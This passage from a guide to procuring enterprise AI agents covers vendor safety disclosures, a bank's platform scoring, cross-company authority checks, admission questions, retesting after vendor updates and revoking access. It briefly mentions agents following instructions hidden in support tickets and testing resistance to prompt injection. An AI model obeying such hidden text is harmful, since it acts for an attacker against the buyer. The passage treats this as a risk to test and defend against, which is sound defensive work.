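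A vendor may have protections that it hasn't described publicly. Staufer and colleagues use "none found" when they could not find public information about a protection, and "none" only when they confirmed that it did not exist. They gave vendors four weeks to correct the entries, but only four of the 30 sent substantive comments. A large customer might get test results under a confidentiality agreement, and vendors may have published more in the past year.

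The incident count is also a poor way to rank products. ServiceNow is among the eight products with reported incidents because of AppOmni's tests, not an attack. Anthropic's Claude Code is also among them, though it was the only product with information on all eight safety topics. A product with no reported incidents may be safe, or nobody may have examined it closely.

Many business vendors have passed an audit such as SOC 2, which examines how a company protects data. These audits are useful, but they don't test whether an agent follows instructions hidden in a support ticket. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses build agents, holds certificates from such audits and reports that an outside company tested the product by trying to break into it. Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results for that test.

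### What a bank learned from ten demonstrations

A buyer can also ask vendors to demonstrate their products. The global bank that Ali and colleagues studied had ten platforms demonstrated on three kinds of work: analysing credit risk, answering questions from documents and automating office processes. Panels of staff then scored each platform from 1 to 10 on nine abilities.

The November 2026 paper separates what vendors documented from what the panels observed. This table shows five of the ten platforms:

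| Platform | Documented: how customers build agents | Observed: total score out of 90 | Observed: evaluation and explanation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **H2O.ai** | With little code, or a software kit | 69.2 | 8.4 |
| **Google** | Without code, or with an open-source kit | 67.1 | 7.0 |
| **Microsoft** | With little code, or open-source kits | 63.0 | 7.0 |
| **Glean** | By describing the agent in ordinary language | 43.0 | 5.0 |
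| **Portia AI** | In code, with an open-source kit | 37.0 | 2.3 |

The last column covers ways to monitor an agent, evaluate it and explain what it did. The scores don't show whether these features would work during an incident. The bank helped the vendors prepare, relied on the vendors' own figures for speed and cost, and did not attack any of the platforms.

The nine scores were also suspiciously similar. A platform that did well on memory nearly always did well on unrelated abilities, such as support for common protocols. Ali and colleagues think a good overall impression raised all the scores. Ease of use was the main exception, perhaps because staff could judge it for themselves.

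Under one proposed procedure, a platform would first have to pass a set of basic tests, including correct permissions, complete records and resistance to prompt injection. A high score elsewhere could not make up for failing one of these. The buyer would run the tests on its own systems and repeat each task, because one successful demonstration proves little. An agent that completes a task 90% of the time has a 35% chance of completing it ten times in a row (0.9¹⁰). The procedure is still untested, because the bank did not use it.

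### When two companies' agents work together

A bought agent works for the company that bought it, but delegation is harder when an agent passes a request to another company's agent. Suppose a retailer allows an employee to change orders worth up to $5,000. The employee asks the retailer's purchasing agent to move a delivery, and the purchasing agent contacts a supplier's agent.

The retailer and the supplier don't share an identity provider, the system that verifies who a user is. The supplier may be able to verify that the request came from the retailer, but not that this employee made it or still works there. If the retailer dismisses the employee at noon, the supplier may keep accepting the employee's old authority until a token expires that evening. Two of the unsolved problems Surapani and colleagues list are trusting the other company's identity claims and revoking authority quickly.

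The retailer and supplier don't share a policy language either. The supplier's system may have a single permission to "edit orders", with no way to express the retailer's $5,000 limit. A request to change a $50,000 order would then pass the supplier's check, even though the employee had no right to make it.

Without a shared log, an investigation may not show which company was at fault. The supplier could record only that the retailer's agent asked for a new address, and the retailer only that its agent sent a request. Sending the full actor chain with each request would help, but would also reveal employees' names and details of the retailer's internal systems.

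Some existing methods solve part of the problem. OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs its web requests, so a website can confirm which product sent them. It was the only one of the 30 products in the index that did. The signature doesn't show what the user was allowed to request. Verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that one organisation issues and another can check, could carry that information. Surapani and colleagues consider them promising but immature, partly because companies haven't settled whose credentials to trust or how to cancel them.

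For now, the retailer can check the $5,000 limit at its own gateway before a request leaves. The supplier can give the retailer's agent an account that allows only a few kinds of change. If both companies record the same request number, they can at least match their logs after a mistake.

### Questions to ask before admission

The platform team should get answers to these questions before it adds an outside agent or tool to its registry. Most of them are worth asking about in-house agents too.

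| Question | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|
| **Which companies receive our data, and how long do they keep it?** | A list of every company involved, with deletion dates in the contract |
| **Can we narrow the permissions?** | A trial with a separate account that has only the permissions the job needs |
| **What can it do if hostile text takes control?** | The company's own attack tests, run on a copy with no real data |
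| **Can we trace an action to a person?** | Log entries from the trial, including refused calls |
| **Can we stop one agent during a task?** | A successful stop during the trial, without shutting down the others |
| **How quickly does the vendor fix flaws?** | Dates of past fixes, and a deadline in the contract for serious ones |

The trial should include the product's default settings, which can be too broad, as they were on Google's Vertex AI. If a vendor can't answer a question, the company could still admit the product for work where the answer matters less. An agent that only searches public documents doesn't need the same evidence as one that pays refunds.

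### After the vendor's next update

A vendor's product may behave differently after it passes a customer's tests, because the vendor may change the model, rewrite its hidden instructions or add a tool without any change to the customer's own code. HubSpot's Breeze, for instance, selects its model automatically, so customers can't assume it still uses the model they tested.

Surapani and colleagues recommend requiring a new approval when an agent gains a tool or a tool's definition changes. The gateway can store a hash of each approved tool description and block the tool if the hash no longer matches. This would catch an email tool that gains the ability to delete messages if the vendor updates the description, but not if the vendor changes only the code.

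The company has to keep testing to catch hidden changes. Suppose an agent normally fails 2% of tasks, and an update raises this to 10%. The company runs 50 test tasks a night and sends an alert if at least four fail. The alert has about a 75% chance of catching the change on the first night, and about a 2% chance of going off on a night when nothing has changed. A sample this small would probably miss rare dangerous actions, so the limits on the agent's actions still have to hold after an update.

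Where possible, the contract should let the company stay on a tested version for a while and require the vendor to give notice of changes, with an exception for urgent security fixes. If the vendor can't offer a fixed version, the company can pause the agent's riskiest permissions after each announced update until it passes the company's tests.

### When the contract ends

Cancelling a subscription to an outside agent doesn't necessarily end the agent's access. Employees may have let it use their email or calendars, the platform may hold service accounts and keys for it, and other agents may still call its tools. LiteLLM's unrevoked key shows how much harm a forgotten credential can do.

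A registry that lists every credential and connection makes removal much easier. The platform team should first export any logs that only the vendor holds, because it may lose them when the account closes. Then it can:

1. Suspend the agent and block its route through the gateway.
2. Revoke its tokens, keys, service accounts and the permissions that employees granted it.
3. Remove its scheduled jobs and its tools from other agents' settings.
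4. Try the old credentials and confirm that every system refuses them.
5. Get written confirmation that the vendor has deleted the company's data, including the agent's memory and any copies held by subcontractors.

The registry should mark the agent as retired instead of deleting its entry. Surapani and colleagues keep these two steps separate so that investigators can still trace the agent's past actions. The company can test its own side of the removal, but it usually has to take the vendor's word that the data is gone. Before admitting an agent, it should therefore decide which data it would be willing to leave with the vendor if that promise were false.
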